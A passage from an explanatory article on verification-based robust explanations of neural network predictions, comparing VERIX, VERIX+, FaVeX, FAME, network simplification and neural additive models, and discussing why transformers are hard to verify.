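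The checks that fail determine whether the explanation is subset-minimal. Suppose the verifier finds a counterexample when VERIX tries to free pixel 4. The counterexample changes only pixel 4 and some of the pixels from 1 to 3 that VERIX has already freed. Those pixels stay out of the finished explanation, so the same counterexample shows that the explanation would not be robust without pixel 4. Freeing more pixels later can't remove the counterexample, so VERIX never has to try a pixel twice. A complete verifier finds a counterexample whenever a proof is impossible, so every pixel in the explanation has one and none is unnecessary.

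An incomplete verifier may find neither a proof nor a counterexample, in which case VERIX keeps the pixel in the explanation to be safe. The same can happen with the film review "A truly funny but uneven film", where the prediction stays positive as long as the largest falls that the freed words can cause sum to less than 1.7. Suppose the loop has freed "a", "but" and "film" and now tries "truly". The four falls sum to 1.45, so "truly" can be freed. But a verifier that overestimated every sum by a fifth would get 1.74 and could not prove this. The loop would end with "truly", "uneven" and "funny", although "uneven" and "funny" are enough. A time limit can have the same effect on a complete verifier, and Wu and colleagues set one of 300 seconds per check.

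### Why the order matters

With a complete verifier, the loop always ends with a subset-minimal explanation, but the order of the features determines which one. The table shows two runs on the film review. In each row, the sum includes the word being tried and all the words already freed.

| Step | First order | Sum of falls | Result | Second order | Sum of falls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
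| 1 | uneven | 0.80 | free | a | 0.10 | free |
| 2 | truly | 1.40 | free | but | 0.45 | free |
| 3 | film | 1.80 | keep | film | 0.85 | free |
| 4 | but | 1.75 | keep | truly | 1.45 | free |
| 5 | a | 1.50 | free | uneven | 2.25 | keep |
| 6 | funny | 4.00 | keep | funny | 3.95 | keep |

The first order gives {film, but, funny} because freeing "uneven" and "truly" uses 1.40 of the available 1.7, leaving too little to free "film" or "but". The second order starts with the smallest fall and frees four words instead of three, so the explanation is {uneven, funny}.

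Starting with the smallest fall always works for a classifier that adds up its scores, but no such order is guaranteed to work for most neural networks. VERIX therefore relies on an estimate. It changes one pixel *i* of the image *x* and measures how much the network's confidence in the predicted class *c* drops:

sensitivity(*i*) = *f*_c(*x*) − *f*_c(*x′*),

where *x′* is the image with that pixel changed. VERIX ranks the pixels by sensitivity and tries to free the least sensitive ones first. For traffic signs, Wu and colleagues set the changed pixel to 0. For digits, they reversed its brightness from *v* to 1 − *v*, because most of the background is already black and setting those pixels to 0 would leave them as they are.

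They compared this order with a random one:

| Dataset | ε | Order | Average pixels kept | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5% | sensitivity | 180.6 | 175 s |
| MNIST | 5% | random | 294.2 | 157 s |
| GTSRB | 0.5% | sensitivity | 357.0 | 854 s |
| GTSRB | 0.5% | random | 383.5 | 814 s |

Ordering pixels by sensitivity made the explanations 39% smaller for digits but only 7% smaller for traffic signs. The explanations still kept 23% of the pixels in a digit and 35% of those in a sign. For each of the first ten MNIST test images, Wu and colleagues also tried 100 random orders, and the sensitivity order almost always gave a smaller explanation than the random orders did. They suggest using size as a rough guide to which of several explanations to trust. However, all of them carry the same kind of guarantee, and a smaller one just lets more pixels vary.

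The guarantee makes VERIX much slower than methods that don't provide one. Anchors, one such method, took 13 seconds per digit and 26 per sign, but its explanations were larger, and most failed when Wu and colleagues replaced the background. The VERIX times are also for two very small networks. Each had only 20 units that output the larger of zero and their weighted input, and these units cause most of the difficulty of verification.

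Finding an explanation can take much longer depending on the type of network and the size of ε. At ε = 3%, VERIX took 161 seconds per digit for a fully connected network with 20 such units and 4,957 seconds (about 83 minutes) for a convolutional network with the same number. At the same ε, it took 12,935 seconds (about 3.6 hours) to explain a traffic sign with a convolutional network.

### Why black pixels can be part of the reason

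Many of the pixels in VERIX's explanations of digits are black background pixels. A black pixel has the value 0, so it adds nothing to the weighted sums in the network's first layer. But its weights may be large, so brightening it could raise the score of another digit. The word "but" has a similar role in the film review.

Setting pixels to 0 can't show whether black pixels matter to a prediction, because they are already 0. A robust explanation can include them because it is found by considering the other values they could take.

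Wu and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2, whose explanation includes white pixels from the stroke and black pixels around it. Without the white pixels at the bottom, the digit might look like a 7. White pixels along the left or in the middle could turn it into a 0 or a 3, so the explanation also includes black pixels there. The altered images shown with this example are illustrations, not counterexamples that VERIX found.

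The counterexamples are more direct evidence of why VERIX keeps a pixel. If the verifier settles every check, VERIX gets one counterexample for each pixel it keeps, and each counterexample has a predicted class. For a handwritten 1, Wu and colleagues marked which kept pixels had counterexamples that the network classified as 8, 5 or 2. Their markings show, for example, that a certain black pixel was kept because the network could otherwise have classified the image as an 8. But a verifier returns only one counterexample even if there are many, so another run might link the same pixel to a different digit.

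These counterexamples may also look nothing like the digits the network classifies them as. At ε = 5%, a black pixel can only become a very dark grey, so a 1 that the network classifies as an 8 would still look like a 1 to a person. The explanation then shows that faint changes spread across many pixels can alter the prediction, but not that the network would respond to an added stroke as a person would.

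The network also affects how many background pixels an explanation includes. On MNIST, explanations for fully connected networks were scattered across the image, while those for convolutional networks tended to be less scattered. Explanations for a convolutional network that classifies traffic signs mostly left out the area around the sign. Inside the "road work" and "no passing" signs, however, the essential pixels were in the white background rather than the dark shapes.

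Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. The network outputs a distance, so an explanation is robust if the estimate stays within a set tolerance when the pixels outside it change. The pixels in the explanations traced the painted lines, but in some images they also covered an area at the bottom middle. Wu and colleagues explain that where the centreline is absent also gives information about the aircraft's position.

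### A better order

VERIX's sensitivity order doesn't depend on how far the pixels are allowed to change. Reversing a black pixel turns it white, even if the explanation only has to withstand changes of 5%. A mid-grey pixel stays at 0.5 when reversed, so its sensitivity is 0 even if a slight change to it would have a large effect.

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents an improved system, VERIX+, which chooses the order in which to consider pixels. For each pixel, VERIX+ lets the brightness vary by up to ε while the rest of the image stays fixed. It passes this range through the network to compute a lower bound on the predicted class's score. Pixels with the highest lower bounds come first, because changing them appears to reduce the score least. The computations for different pixels are independent,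 so VERIX+ runs them in parallel.

Applied to the film review, this method would correctly order the words from the smallest fall in the total to the largest. The lowest total after replacing one word is 1.60 for "a", 1.35 for "but", 1.30 for "film", 1.10 for "truly", 0.90 for "uneven" and −0.80 for "funny". In a neural network, the order is only an estimate, because the bounds can be loose and don't account for the combined effect of changing several pixels.

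De Palma and colleagues later compared the two orders using a different verifier and other small, fully connected networks. VERIX+'s order gave smaller explanations in all five tests, by 18% and 21% on MNIST, 52% and 66% on GTSRB, and 28% on CIFAR-10. Because a prediction changes only when another class overtakes the predicted one, they also tried ranking pixels by a lower bound on the predicted class's lead instead of its own score. The better of two versions made explanations 8% smaller on CIFAR-10, but both made them larger on one MNIST network.

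### Testing pixels in batches

VERIX+ also saves time by trying to free many pixels with a single check. It splits the ordered list in half and tests whether it can free the whole first half together. If it can, that one check replaces hundreds. If not, it splits that half again and continues, down to single pixels if necessary. It then does the same with the second half.

If the verifier is complete, this binary search gives the same explanation as testing pixels one at a time in the same order. When a whole batch can vary without changing the prediction, any part of it can too, so the one-at-a-time loop would also have freed each pixel. Otherwise, the search divides the batch until it finds which pixels must stay fixed.

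The number of checks VERIX+ makes depends on how many pixels it keeps and where they come in the order. For a digit, two checks are enough if no allowed change to the whole image can alter the prediction. If every pixel has to stay, VERIX+ needs about 1,300 checks, compared with 784 for the simple loop. A good order reduces the number of checks because it tends to group the pixels that VERIX+ can free at the start.

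With ten classes, the verifier may have to rule out nine other predictions separately in each check. VERIX+ also saves time here by starting with the class the network ranks second, so a check that is going to fail usually fails sooner. A successful check still has to rule out all nine. This ordering made the original method 9% faster on a convolutional network for MNIST, where explanations were small, and 31% faster on one for GTSRB, where more of the checks failed.

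The table compares the original VERIX with VERIX+ using the new order, binary search and this ranking of classes. The figures are averages over the first 100 test images, excluding those with empty explanations.

| Network | ε | Pixels, VERIX | Pixels, VERIX+ | Time, VERIX | Time, VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 5% | 186.7 | 179.5 | 92 s | 28 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 5% | 105.7 | 100.8 | 439 s | 42 s |
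| GTSRB, fully connected | 1% | 529.4 | 333.6 | 615 s | 150 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 1% | 569.0 | 355.8 | 1,898 s | 251 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1% | 588.9 | 465.8 | 438 s | 239 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1% | 664.8 | 553.5 | 1,617 s | 371 s |

Wu and colleagues highlight the largest gains for any of the six networks, a 90% reduction in time on MNIST and a 38% reduction in explanation size on GTSRB. The time reduction is for the convolutional MNIST network at ε = 5%, where the average fell from 439 to 42 seconds. Most of this came from binary search, which cut the time from 399 to 46 seconds before they changed the order. The size reduction is for the convolutional GTSRB network at ε = 1%, where a variant of the search based on the QuickXplain algorithm reduced the average to 355.3 pixels. Explanations for MNIST shrank by only 4% to 5%, and the fully connected CIFAR-10 network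 needed 45% less time.

Wu and colleagues suspect that the MNIST explanations improved so little because the original ones were already close to the smallest possible, but they did not compute the smallest explanations to check. The better order helped considerably more on MNIST in tests by De Palma and colleagues. Those tests used other networks and larger values of ε, so both results may be right.

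### The QuickXplain variant

QuickXplain is a 2004 algorithm by Ulrich Junker for finding small sets of conflicting constraints. Huang and Marques-Silva adapted it to robust explanations before VERIX+, but they tested only the simple loop because their networks had too few features for QuickXplain to help. The version in VERIX+ needs fewer checks than theirs.

Like binary search, it splits the features in half and tries to free the first half. If this fails, it tries to free the second half before dividing the first. It can therefore depart from the given order and may find a smaller explanation.

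Suppose the order for the film review is "funny", "uneven", "truly", "film", "but", "a". Binary search and the simple loop both keep "funny", free "uneven" and "truly", and then have to keep "film" and "but". QuickXplain can't free "funny", "uneven" and "truly" together, but it can free the whole second half, whose falls sum to 0.85. When it returns to the first half, it can still free "truly". Its explanation is {funny, uneven}, which has two words instead of three.

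This flexibility helps most when the order is poor. With VERIX's sensitivity order, switching from binary search to QuickXplain reduced the average explanation for the convolutional GTSRB network from 569.0 to 506.0 pixels. With the order from VERIX+, the same switch reduced the average only from 355.8 to 355.3 pixels and increased the time from 251 to 330 seconds. Nearly all of the 38% reduction from 569.0 to 355.3 pixels therefore came from the better order.

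Binary search can be slower than testing pixels one at a time when an explanation keeps many pixels, because most batches fail and dividing them takes extra checks. De Palma and colleagues found it faster on every small fully connected network they tested, but slower in three of four tests on larger convolutional networks.

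## What happens when the network is too large to check exactly?

On large networks, many robustness checks end with neither a proof nor a counterexample. The deletion loop has to keep every pixel whose check is inconclusive, so the explanation stays robust but ends up larger.

Wu and colleagues measured this growth by running VERIX with two verifiers on the same small networks. One was complete, apart from its time limit. The other, DeepPoly, is incomplete because it only computes bounds on the network's outputs.

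| Dataset | ε | Pixels, complete | Time, complete | Pixels, incomplete | Time, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5% | 180.6 | 175 s | 330.8 | 106 s |
| GTSRB | 0.5% | 357.0 | 854 s | 385.2 | 858 s |

For digits, the incomplete verifier took 39% less time, but the average explanation grew from 23% of the image to 42%. For traffic signs, explanations grew by only 8% and the search took just as long. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to ε. When pixels can change by only 0.5%, simple bounds are often tight enough to settle a check, so the complete verifier rarely has to search further.

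A complete verifier runs out of time on a large network. De Palma and colleagues ran the standard search on a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLU units, allowing 60 seconds per check. After hours of computation per image, the search had found no counterexamples. The explanations were robust, but the search had not shown that any pixel in them was necessary.

### Separating undecided features from the rest

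De Palma and colleagues' algorithm, FaVeX, treats undecided features differently. It sorts features into three groups:

- Features are invariant if the verifier has proved that the prediction stays the same when they all vary together.
- A feature is counterfactual if the verifier found a counterexample when that feature varied along with the invariant and unknown ones.
- A feature is unknown if the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

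The explanation consists of the counterfactual and unknown features. The standard loop holds an undecided feature fixed for the rest of the search, while FaVeX lets it keep varying. De Palma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small classifier trained on breast cancer data, which has nine features:

| Feature | Standard loop | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | proof, so free | proof, so invariant |
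| 6 | counterexample, so keep | counterexample, so counterfactual |
| 7 | timeout, so keep | timeout, so unknown |
| 8 | proof, so free | counterexample, so counterfactual |
| 9 | timeout, so keep | counterexample, so counterfactual |

When FaVeX tests feature 9, feature 7 can still vary, so the set of allowed inputs is larger and a counterexample is easier to find. The standard loop stays close to the limit of what the verifier can prove, where counterexamples are rare or don't exist.

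The drawback is a longer explanation, with four features instead of three. Feature 8 is unnecessary, because the standard loop proved that it can vary along with features 1 to 5. De Palma and colleagues' definition requires that the verifier can't add any feature of the explanation to the invariant ones, so their example doesn't meet it. Another pass with feature 7 held fixed would remove feature 8.

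### What the counterfactual features guarantee

Holding both the counterfactual and the unknown features fixed guarantees the prediction. The verifier has not proved that the prediction stays the same when the unknown features also vary, so fixing the counterfactual features alone gives no guarantee. If the prediction does stay the same, the counterfactual features are a subset-minimal explanation, because letting any one of them vary as well allows a counterexample.

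Both outcomes are possible for the review "A truly funny but uneven film", where the prediction stays positive as long as the falls of the replaced words sum to less than 1.7. If the verifier overestimates every sum by a fifth, as in the earlier example, it can't determine whether "truly" can be freed along with "a", "but" and "film". FaVeX therefore classes "truly" as unknown, then finds that "uneven" and "funny" are counterfactual. These two words are enough to imply the prediction, although the verifier can't prove it.

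Suppose that FaVeX starts with "uneven", "truly" and "film", and that its search misses counterexamples in which the total only just drops below zero. FaVeX frees "uneven" and "truly". Replacing "film" as well can lower the total to −0.10, but the search misses this, so FaVeX marks "film" as unknown. With "film" still allowed to vary, the search finds counterexamples for "but", "a" and "funny". Keeping only these three counterfactual words fixed does not guarantee the prediction, because the worst replacements of "uneven", "truly" and "film" change it. The three also include "a", which is not in any subset-minimal explanation of this review.

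De Palma and colleagues argue that counterfactual features matter more to the prediction than unknown ones, but a feature can be "unknown" just because the search for counterexamples was too weak. On the same ten digits, with the pixels in the same order, FaVeX found an average of 160 counterfactual pixels, while a simpler search that tested one pixel at a time found 129.

### Results on larger networks

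De Palma and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, one with about 24,600 units of the kind that makes verification difficult and one with 230,000. They used the same algorithm to compute standard explanations and explanations with a separate group of unknown pixels, so the comparison shows the effect of the new definition:

| Units | Dataset | ε | Pixels, standard | Time, standard | Counterfactual pixels | Unknown pixels | Time, new definition |
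|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,600 | MNIST | 0.25 | 247.8 | 45 min | 160.3 | 94.4 | 10 min |
| 24,600 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 461.0 | 150 min | 210.4 | 251.7 | 19 min |
| 230,000 | MNIST | 0.25 | 452.0 | 239 min | 207.3 | 249.3 | 74 min |
| 230,000 | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 730.7 | 425 min | 467.0 | 266.3 | 109 min |

The new definition made explanations less than 3% larger and reduced the time by 69% to 87%. Much of the time saved probably comes from the counterexamples, since finding one ends a check that would otherwise run until the time limit. The standard explanations in these tests contained no pixel with a counterexample.

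The explanations are still very long. On the larger network, they include 58% of the pixels in a digit and 72% of those in a photograph. The results for this network are also averages over only three images per dataset.

### Reusing work from earlier checks

Consecutive checks are often nearly identical, since the next one may let just one more pixel vary. FaVeX uses this in two ways.

A verifier usually settles a hard check by splitting it into cases. It picks a unit and separately considers the inputs for which the unit outputs zero and those for which it passes on its weighted input. If a case is still too hard, the verifier splits it again on another unit. FaVeX saves the final list of cases and starts the next check from that list instead of from the whole problem. In the breast cancer example, one check ended with three cases, and the next started from those three. The verifier still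 has to prove each case again, because another feature can now vary.

FaVeX also reuses earlier results when it searches for counterexamples. It starts from the input that came closest to changing the prediction in the previous check and varies only the newly added pixels. This covers a small but promising part of the allowed inputs.

These shortcuts made a large difference on a fully connected network with 100 units:

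| Search | GTSRB, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel at a time | 688 s | 468 s |
| Binary search, as in VERIX+ | 477 s | 198 s |
| Binary search with saved cases | 275 s | 111 s |
| Binary search with saved cases and the narrower attack | 55 s | 25 s |
| FaVeX | 30 s | 14 s |

The last improvement is to switch to one pixel at a time once binary search has narrowed a batch to a single pixel that it can't free.

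Saving cases made almost no difference on the two larger convolutional networks. De Palma and colleagues think this is because these networks have so many units that a split which helps one check is unlikely to help the next. The narrower attack still reduced the average time per digit on the 230,000-unit network from 152 to 90 minutes.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, reuse conclusions from earlier checks rather than starting points. If a verifier proves that no counterexample has one particular unit active and another inactive, that combination is called a conflict. The verifier can skip it in any later check whose inputs all belong to the earlier set, because a subset of those inputs can't contain a new counterexample.

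This condition limits when conflicts help in the search for an explanation. In the deletion loop, each success enlarges the set of pixels that vary, so the next check covers inputs that the old conflict may not rule out. In binary search, when a batch fails, the search next checks half of it. That check covers only inputs from the earlier one, so the earlier conflicts still apply. Elsaleh and colleagues added conflict reuse to the Marabou verifier and tested it on three tasks, including finding subset-minimal explanations. The reuse made verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

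### Freeing many pixels at once

FaVeX still spends most of its time on individual pixels. The method in *FAME* can free hundreds of pixels together, without testing them in a fixed order.

Testing every feature separately, in parallel, and freeing all those that pass would be faster but unsound. In the film review, "truly", "uneven" and "film" would each pass, although they form a flipping set, so replacing all three can change the prediction. The separate tests don't reveal this because they give only a yes or no for each word, without measuring how much of the available 1.7 it uses up.

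FAME obtains that information from linear bounds. For each class *i* other than the predicted one, it computes a weighted sum of the pixel values that is never smaller than the lead of class *i* over the predicted class. For the original image, this gives a starting value *b*ᵢ, which is negative if the predicted class is safely ahead. Each pixel *j* then has a worst-case contribution *g*ᵢⱼ, the most that changing it can add to the sum. A set of pixels *A* can vary together without changing the prediction if

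*b*ᵢ + Σ *g*ᵢⱼ ≤ 0 for every other class *i*,

where the sum runs over the pixels in *A*. In the film review, there is only one other class, *b* is −1.7 and the contributions are the words' largest falls.

Choosing which pixels to free is then a knapsack problem, where the aim is to pack as many items as possible without exceeding a weight limit. Each pixel is an item, its contribution is its weight, and −*b*ᵢ is the limit. With two classes, the best choice is to free pixels in order of increasing contribution until the next one would push the total over the limit. With more classes, each pixel has a different weight for each limit, and finding the best choice is NP-hard.

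FAME therefore uses a greedy rule, which *FAME* illustrates with limits of 10 and 20 for two rival classes:

| Pixel | Share of the limit of 10 | Share of the limit of 20 | Larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/10 = 0.20 | 8/20 = 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 4/20 = 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 3/10 = 0.30 | 3/20 = 0.15 | 0.30 |

The rule frees pixel 3 first because the larger of its two shares is smaller than that of any other pixel. It can then free pixel 1, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. Freeing pixel 2 as well would bring the first total to 12, so pixel 2 stays fixed. In tests on four small networks, one round of this rule took about a tenth as long as an exact solver and left only about six to nine more pixels in the explanation.

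The linear bounds are loose when every pixel can vary at once, so FAME starts by assuming that at most *m* pixels change. It computes bounds under that assumption for different values of *m* and frees the largest batch of pixels it can. It then computes new bounds that let the freed pixels and a limited number of others vary, and repeats this until it can't free any more. Finally, it tests the remaining pixels one at a time, still using linear bounds.

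The resulting explanation is robust, but some pixels may remain in it only because the bounds are loose. To settle these cases, an optional last stage uses adversarial attacks to look for pixels that have to stay, then passes the undecided ones to VERIX+ with an exact verifier. The attacks can run in parallel because a counterexample for one pixel remains valid when other pixels are also kept. For example, if "a", "but", "film" and "truly" are already free in the film review, separate attacks can show that "uneven" and "funny" both have to stay.

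### FAME and VERIX+ compared

*FAME* compares the method with VERIX+ on small networks for digits and traffic signs:

| Network | VERIX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME followed by VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.2 pixels, 13.9 s | 225.1 pixels, 8.8 s | 224.4 pixels, 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.8 pixels, 56.7 s | 122.1 pixels, 5.6 s | 113.5 pixels, 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313.4 pixels, 56.2 s | 332.7 pixels, 5.3 s | 332.7 pixels, 9.3 s |
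| GTSRB, convolutional | 338.3 pixels, 185.0 s | 322.4 pixels, 7.4 s | 322.4 pixels, 138.1 s |

On the fully connected GTSRB network, FAME's explanations were 6% larger, at about 333 pixels instead of 313, although the paper claims that FAME consistently gives smaller ones. The exact last stage didn't help because FAME's earlier choices had already led to a larger explanation. An exact verifier can remove unnecessary pixels from an explanation, but it can't exchange one subset-minimal explanation for a smaller one that includes different pixels.

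For this network, a single round of the greedy rule left an average of 243 pixels, fewer than the 333 left after repeated rounds. This result is unexplained. More rounds can only free more pixels by design, so the two averages may cover different images.

On all four networks, the exact stage removed fewer than nine pixels on average, so most of the pixels that FAME kept were necessary given the ones it had freed. For the convolutional GTSRB network, this stage took more than two minutes and removed none. Giving up the proof of minimality therefore made explanations only slightly larger in these tests, but these networks were small enough for linear bounds to work well.

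*FAME* reports results for ResNet-2B, a network for CIFAR-10 photographs with five convolutional layers and shortcut connections between some of them. VERIX+ with an exact verifier consistently ran out of time or memory on this network. With ε = 2/255, a single round of FAME freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeating the rounds and recomputing the bounds along the way freed 476, or about 47%, and took 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor.

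However, the paper reports that the full procedure, including the final tests of individual pixels, frees an average of only 241 pixels "across the full dataset". Those tests can free pixels but not fix them again, so the figures of 476 and 241 can't come from the same images. If 241 is the right average for all images, the average explanation still includes 76% of the photograph.

### Explaining a simplified network first

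Another approach is to make the network smaller before checking it. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues merge units that behave similarly over the allowed inputs. For example, many units may output values close to 1 for every allowed input, so a single unit can replace them. Merging introduces an error, so the simplified network outputs a range of scores for each class instead of a single score. An explanation holds for the simplified network if the lowest possible score for the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score for any other class.

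The ranges always contain the original network's scores, so any explanation that is robust for the simplified network is also robust for the original. An explanation can be robust for the original but not for the simplified network, because the ranges may be too wide to prove its robustness.

Bassan and colleagues illustrate such a proof with a small network that has three inputs and three hidden units. For the input (0, 1, 1), the network scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46, so it predicts class 2. Suppose an explanation keeps the second and third inputs fixed while the first varies between 0 and 1. The hidden units then range from 3 to 5, 3 to 5 and 6 to 7. The score for class 1 lies between 15 and 22 and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55. The explanation is robust because class 2 scores higher throughout these ranges.

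If we merged all three hidden units into one with a range of 3 to 7, the scores would lie between 12 and 28 for class 1 and between 31 and 59 for class 2. These ranges are much wider, but they still don't overlap, so the simplified network is enough to prove the explanation is robust. If they did overlap, we would not know whether the explanation had failed or the simplification was too crude.

The method first finds an explanation using a heavily simplified network, then refines the network by restoring some of the merged units and tries to remove more features. Each explanation is a subset of the one before. If refinement continues until it reaches the original network and the verifier settles every check, the final explanation is subset-minimal. A user can stop at any stage and still have a robust explanation.

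The method saves time if checks on small networks can free most of the features, leaving only a few for the slow checks. In one of Bassan and colleagues' examples, a small percentage of the network was enough to find most of the final explanation. They report that the method produced much smaller explanations than earlier verification-based methods and ran substantially faster. How much simplification helps depends on the network and on ε, since units that behave alike over a small range of inputs may behave differently over a larger one.

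### Networks that are easier to explain

All of these methods take the network as given. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, instead choose a type of network for which even a smallest explanation is cheap to find. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

*f*(*x*) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ).

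As with the film review classifier, a smallest explanation keeps the features with the largest falls. Here, though, each fall depends on the lowest value that a small network reaches within the allowed range, and finding that value exactly is usually infeasible.

Bassan and colleagues' algorithm needs only the order of the falls, not their exact sizes. For example, it can rank "film" below "truly" if the fall for "film" is between 0.3 and 0.5 and the fall for "truly" is between 0.55 and 0.7. The algorithm uses a verifier to narrow each feature's range until no two ranges overlap. Features with nearly equal falls need more checks, but each check involves only a small network with one input, and the algorithm can process all features in parallel.

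A binary search over the ranked features then finds how many of them can vary together. For the film review, the order is "a", "but", "film", "truly", "uneven", "funny". The search frees the first three words, which works, then the first five, which fails, and then the first four, which works. The smallest explanation is therefore {uneven, funny}, found in three checks instead of the deletion loop's six. After the initial ranking, a binary search over 1,000 features would take about ten checks instead of 1,000. In Bassan and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm was faster than existing methods that look only for subset-minimal explanations, and its explanations were smaller.

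People usually interpret additive models by plotting the output of each small network. Bassan and colleagues use a model trained on credit data to show how this can mislead. A user might conclude from the plots that one feature alone guarantees a positive prediction, although small changes in either of two other features can reverse it. Plots based on sampled points can also miss a narrow dip in a curve, while a verifier considers the whole curve.

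### What additive networks cost in accuracy

An additive model can't represent interactions between features. Suppose a sentiment classifier should predict "positive" for "good" and "not bad", and "negative" for "bad" and "not good". In an additive model, adding "not" changes the score by the same amount whichever word follows. That amount would have to be negative to make "not good" negative and positive to make "not bad" positive, so no additive model can classify all four correctly.

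Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues study models that add up the outputs of networks with several inputs each in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026). They report that these models are much more accurate than standard additive ones in tests on nine benchmarks. But they prove that, in the worst case, allowing interactions among even a small, fixed number of features makes finding a smallest explanation as hard as for an unrestricted network.

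They handle this in two ways. If the groups of interacting features have limited overlap, the algorithm can still find a smallest explanation. Otherwise, they use a stricter test that lets a feature take a different value in each small network that uses it. They can then compute each network's largest fall separately and add up the falls, as in the film review.

In one of their examples, a model has three yes-or-no features and adds up two small networks. One uses features 1 and 2, and the other uses features 2 and 3. The explanation keeps features 1 and 3, so only feature 2 can vary:

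| Value of feature 2 | Output for features 1 and 2 | Output for features 2 and 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The total is 1 for either value, so the explanation is robust. The stricter test also allows feature 2 to be 0 in one network and 1 in the other, which gives a total of −4, so it rejects the explanation. Any explanation that passes the stricter test is robust, but the smallest one that passes may include features that robustness doesn't require. Refaeli and colleagues found that these explanations were still significantly smaller than the ones the standard deletion loop produced, and often faster to compute.

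### What each method gives up

None of these methods gives up robustness itself, provided the user keeps the whole explanation fixed:

| Method | What it establishes | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| VERIX with an incomplete verifier, or FAME alone | The kept pixels fix the prediction | Proof that each kept pixel is necessary |
| FaVeX | The counterfactual and unknown features together fix the prediction | Certainty about the unknown features |
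| Abstraction, stopped early | The kept features fix the original network's prediction | Subset-minimality |
| Additive networks | The explanation is a smallest one | Interactions between features, often at a cost in accuracy |
| Additive networks with interactions, stricter test | The kept features fix the prediction | A guarantee that no robust explanation is smaller |

The additive methods don't help explain an existing network, but someone who can still choose the model could train an additive one and compare its accuracy with an ordinary network's. The drop in accuracy may be acceptable on a table with a few dozen columns. It is likely to be much larger for text and images, where the meaning of one word or pixel depends heavily on the others.

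In practice, the other methods also restrict the choice of model. De Palma and colleagues took their 230,000-unit networks from research on certified training, which trains networks so that verifiers can prove them robust. ResNet-2B had also been trained against adversarial changes of up to 2/255. An ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to verify, leaving more pixels undecided.

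De Palma and colleagues note that even with this training, computing an explanation takes roughly an hour per image. Their largest network has 17 million parameters, which they describe as small compared with many networks in real-world use. They tested only networks that have no feedback connections and whose units output the larger of zero and their weighted input, because current verifiers handle these best. They think extending the approach to other types of network will first require better verifiers.

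## Can explanations of large language models be tested in this way?

Verifiers are still too limited for state-of-the-art models, as Bassan and colleagues acknowledge in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. Researchers therefore test explanations of large language models with weaker methods, which differ in what a successful test proves.

The same paper includes a small language experiment. It uses a network from safeNLP, a benchmark based on medical safety texts and the only language task in the annual competition for neural network verifiers. The explanations kept 6.67 features on average and took about 0.7 seconds each to compute.

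However, each feature in this experiment is apparently one number in an embedding of the input, not a word, since Bassan and colleagues varied that embedding by up to ε. When an embedding represents a whole sentence, replacing one word can change all of its numbers. Keeping seven of the numbers fixed therefore doesn't correspond to keeping any particular words, and a reader can't learn from them which words matter. There may also be no other sentence that shares those seven numbers.

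The guarantee also starts from the embedding, so it doesn't cover the step that turns the sentence into numbers. Bassan and colleagues write that varying the embedding in this way preserves the sentence's meaning. That is true only if sentences with nearby embeddings have similar meanings, which the verifier doesn't check. They present the experiment only to show that their method works outside images. Simplifying the network first saved only 0.05 seconds, because the network had few nonlinear units.

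### Why transformers are hard to verify

Large language models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. For each word, attention computes a weighted average of numbers that represent the words in the text. To get the weights, it multiplies numbers from pairs of words and passes the results through a function that makes them positive and scales them to add up to 1.

These steps make simple bounds very loose. Suppose attention averages two words that both have the value 1. Each weight can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, but the two always add up to 1, so the average is always 1. Interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent and gives a range from 0.4 to 1.6. Products of numbers that vary together cause the same problem. Better methods track some of these relationships, but they take more computation, and the remaining error can grow from layer to layer.

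Exact verification is also harder. Exact verifiers split a hard check into cases in which every unit is linear. This doesn't work for attention, which contains products and exponentials. These remain curved however finely the verifier divides the range, so splitting reduces the error of a linear approximation but never removes it.

Long texts add to the difficulty. Attention compares every word with every other word, so a 50-word review has about 2,500 pairs and a 2,000-word document has about 4 million. A model repeats these comparisons many times in each layer. After the first attention layer, the numbers for a kept word also depend on the omitted words, so every position in the text can vary. The deletion loop would need 2,000 checks to explain one prediction about the longer document.

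Language models also split text into tokens, which can be words or parts of words. A replacement with more tokens than the original word moves everything after it to a new position, and a box around the original embeddings doesn't cover that change. If the model writes its answer as text, it feeds each token it produces back in as input, so a verifier would have to follow many possible answers. Someone would then have to decide which differences between two written answers count as a change in the prediction, which is easy for "positive" and "negative" but not for a paragraph of advice.

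Verifiers also need the network's weights, which companies often keep private. *SAFER* doesn't need them because it certifies a different classifier, one that averages the results of a model such as BERT over many randomly altered copies of a text. It then bounds how much any allowed substitution could change the average. If the kept words stayed fixed in every copy, a successful test would show with high statistical confidence that no allowed substitution of the other words can change the averaged prediction, though the original model's prediction could still change.

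### Running every combination

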